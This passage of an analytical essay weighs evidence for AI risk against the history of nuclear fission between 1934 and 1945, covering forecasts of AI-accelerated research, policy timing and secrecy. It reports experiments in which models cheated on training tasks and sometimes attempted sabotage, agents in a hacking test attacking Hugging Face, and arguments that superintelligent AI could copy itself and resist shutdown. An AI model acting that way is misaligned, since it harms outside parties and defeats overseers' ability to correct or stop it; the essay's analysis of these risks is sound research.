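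They also found that if the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved 75 to 90 per cent less in other situations. The researchers had supplied the documents and chosen tasks where cheating was possible, so the 12 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary model would attempt sabotage.

These experiments put the second claim at the fourth stage. Training on a narrow task can produce broad misbehaviour that nobody asked for, and other researchers can repeat the work. The claim would reach the fifth stage only if someone showed that such tendencies persist through the corrections developers normally make, or grow stronger as models become more capable. The remedy's success is evidence against persistence, at least for the kind of cheating that MacDiarmid and colleagues knew to look for.

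### Whether the harm could last

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist attempts to switch it off. He expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, to do all three. He also contrasts AI with the fear that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists checked that fear by calculation before the test, but nobody has done a comparable calculation for AI.

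Browne describes how harm could become permanent, but his evidence is mostly that eminent scientists believe it could. The computer scientist Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI ran experimental agents on a hacking test and the agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Newport blames reckless experimenters. The attack showed that agents can harm people outside a laboratory, but it was nothing like a permanent loss of control.

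METR also took a moderate view of last summer's strongest systems. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

Researchers can't test the claim that people could permanently lose control of AI the way they test the others. Frisch demonstrated fission by splitting a few atoms, which endangered no one, but a full demonstration of permanent loss of control would be the disaster itself. Researchers can test parts of the claim, such as whether an AI can break into computers or copy itself. Some of those abilities are real, but the claim as a whole is still at the third stage.

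| Claim | Stage | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will become capable enough | Fourth, partly fifth | METR's estimate of 1.9 times faster progress at Anthropic | Proof that the acceleration feeds itself |
| Training can produce unintended aims | Fourth | The experiments of Betley, MacDiarmid and their colleagues | Measurements of whether such aims persist or grow |
| Such systems could do lasting harm | Third | Agents that have caused limited harm | Any demonstration that people could not recover |

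### The case for 1934

On one reading, people who fear AI today are where Szilard was in 1934, with an idea that is right in outline but lacks an essential part. Newport holds this view, though he does not make the comparison. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that building one may be impossible, and that it is at least "many, many key technical innovations" away. He thinks larger language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, will not be enough. In his view, people who say AI will find the missing innovations itself are avoiding the technical details.

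Epoch's result supports him, because finding a new technique is exactly what the models failed to do. OpenAI's researchers also complained about their agents' judgment, and credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model of the autumn. For the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that an agent had helped to generate key insights. In October the company released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs, so AI can clearly have useful ideas in at least one field. (It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error in a sign.)

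Szilard could name the part he was missing, an element that emits more neutrons than it absorbs, and physicists who doubted him could have tested uranium. Newport's essay does not name the missing innovations, so it is hard to know what would change his mind. A sceptic about AI could set a test in advance, for example by agreeing that an agent that matched the human technique in Epoch's test would have the missing part.

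Nor is 1934 an entirely comforting comparison, since the substance that Szilard needed was already splitting, unrecognised, in Fermi's laboratory.

### The case for spring 1939

Cotra and others who are more alarmed think the evidence is closer to that of April 1939, when physicists had measured the neutrons from fission but did not know how large a bomb would be. Researchers have now measured a speed-up in AI research and produced unintended behaviour in the laboratory. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment similarly and emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

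METR's figure does not show whether AI progress would keep accelerating, just as Szilard and Zinn's neutron count did not show whether a chain reaction would grow. A company can double its rate of progress once and then stay at that rate. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

Cotra's own argument is that AI has to provide ever more help just to keep progress at double speed, because the number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate. Mowshowitz could answer that AI has been providing this increasing help for months. But METR saw only about a year of faster progress, and thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed at the start.

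Secrecy is another similarity to 1939. Anthropic said it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is close to Szilard's reason for withholding the neutron count. It may be a good reason, but secrecy also keeps other experts from checking the evidence, as it did with Szilard's patent. They cannot check the evidence behind METR's judgment about how much of the acceleration came from AI, so on that point the warning is less credible than the French paper of April 1939, which any well-equipped laboratory could test.

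### The case against using either date

AI may have no equivalent of the number of neutrons per fission, a single quantity that one experiment could measure and that would settle the question. Both comparisons assume that it does. The teams in Paris and New York got 3.5 and 2, but they were measuring the same thing, and both knew that a chain reaction needed more than one neutron per fission. There is no such threshold to compare a speed-up of 1.9 with. OpenAI counts finished tasks, METR compares rates on an index, and Google DeepMind considers the whole process of research, so all three could be right.

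*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the skills AI needs for AI research and development have become harder to test. The second and third claims have no agreed unit of measurement. A model that gives hostile answers 20 per cent of the time on chosen questions is not twice as close to taking over as one that does so 10 per cent of the time.

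However, this contrast overstates how much the neutron count resolved. Physicists who agreed on the count still disagreed about the bomb, just as people who accept METR's figure now disagree about what will follow.

The evidence for the three claims about AI risk compares to different dates. Spring 1939 is a fair comparison for the capability claim, because people have measured the relevant effect and are arguing about its scale. The claim about lasting harm is closer to 1934, though its evidence is weak partly because testing it would be dangerous. The claim about aims falls in between, and the measurement it lacks is harder to make than counting neutrons.

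### How long people had in the 1930s

Even if we read the evidence correctly, we would not know how much time is left. The atomic case suggests how uneven the intervals between developments can be. Here, Szilard's idea is dated from the traditional date in September 1933, and fission from 6 January 1939, when Hahn and Strassmann published their paper.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea | Published fission | About five years and four months |
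| Published fission | The first printed mention of explosives, 11 February 1939 | 36 days |
| Published fission | The German conference, 29 April 1939 | 16 weeks |
| Published fission | The first test, 16 July 1945 | About six and a half years |

Someone who judged the danger by recent progress would have been least worried just before the danger became real. Szilard asked to withdraw his patent in December 1938, the same month that Hahn and Strassmann found the barium. A government that waited for the evidence still had more than six years before the first test, because a bomb needed huge factories. But the people who wanted to keep the neutron count secret had only 15 weeks between the news of fission and the publication of the French figure on 22 April.

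AI might leave less time after the decisive discovery than atomic weapons did, since an improved program can run on existing computers, or more time if progress depends on computing power that takes years to build. The atomic intervals don't show which is more likely.

### When preparation is premature or overdue

Whether a warning is early or late depends on what people are supposed to do about it. Preparation is overdue if it needs more time than is left, and premature if there is plenty of time and waiting would improve the work or reduce the resources it needs by enough to outweigh the added risk of being late.

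By this definition, secrecy in 1939 was overdue. The American committee that reviewed papers on fission started in mid-1940, about sixteen months after Szilard wrote to Joliot in February 1939. At that pace, physicists would have had to begin in December 1937 to have such a system ready by 22 April 1939, when the French paper appeared. That is a year before anyone found barium in irradiated uranium. The estimate is rough, because the war made scientists much more willing to agree to secrecy. Buying uranium was not overdue, since Britain began to look for supplies four days after the French paper appeared and had no need to start sooner.

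In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. The proposal came at about the right time, even though his physics was wrong. Physicists did not yet know which results on neutrons were dangerous, so they would have had to hide all of them, which would have seriously disrupted research. But they could have agreed in advance, with very little disruption, what to do if anyone found a substance that multiplied neutrons.

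Forecasts for AI leave very different amounts of time to prepare. Suppose a safety measure takes three years to prepare. If Cotra's naive extrapolation is right, work on it should have started two years ago. Others, such as the researcher Ege Erdil, expect a longer wait. A forecaster whose best guess is 2040, which would allow a start in 2037, might also see a 20 per cent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. In that case, a three-year effort begun today would have a one in five chance of finishing too late.

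A quicker measure, ready within a few months, shows how to weigh the cost of waiting. Suppose people put it off until 2029. Take the same 20 per cent, and assume that such AI leads to a permanent loss of control one time in ten, and that the measure would prevent one such loss in ten. Waiting then adds

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002,

or one chance in 500 of a catastrophe that people could have avoided. Many would pay a good deal to remove a risk of that size, but not any price. The sum is no better than its inputs. All three are only illustrations, and the true values could be very different.

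The burden of acting early varies even more than the forecasts do. OpenAI has proposed that laboratories publish regular indicators of recursive self-improvement, which would be useful on almost any view of the risk and take them little effort. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence and then persuade other countries to do the same. A ban could mean losing great benefits if the danger is small or distant, so it needs stronger evidence than a request for data does.

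The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, proposes an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that society has longer to prepare, Axios' *First look* reports. If the technology would take about that long anyway, the world might give up little by agreeing to wait. It would give up far more if Cotra's extrapolation is right, but it would also need the delay most in that case.

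People can support early action without accepting the whole argument about AI risk. Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale but still wants someone to intervene, because he thinks the race to build it makes companies careless now. He thinks intervention would not hold back AI in general, since many useful systems have little to do with language models. If he is right about that, restrictions on the largest laboratories would have few drawbacks and could be worthwhile even if the predicted catastrophe never comes.

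Anthropic has tied part of its safety policy to a measurement to try to avoid choosing a date. The threshold is AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress, which Cotra summarises as a doubling of the fastest earlier sustained rate, where AI could plausibly explain the doubling. This resembles the agreement that physicists could have made in 1935. But a laboratory could have tested whether a substance gave out extra neutrons, whereas people already disagree about whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. The company told investors in the autumn that it might reach the threshold imminently. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.
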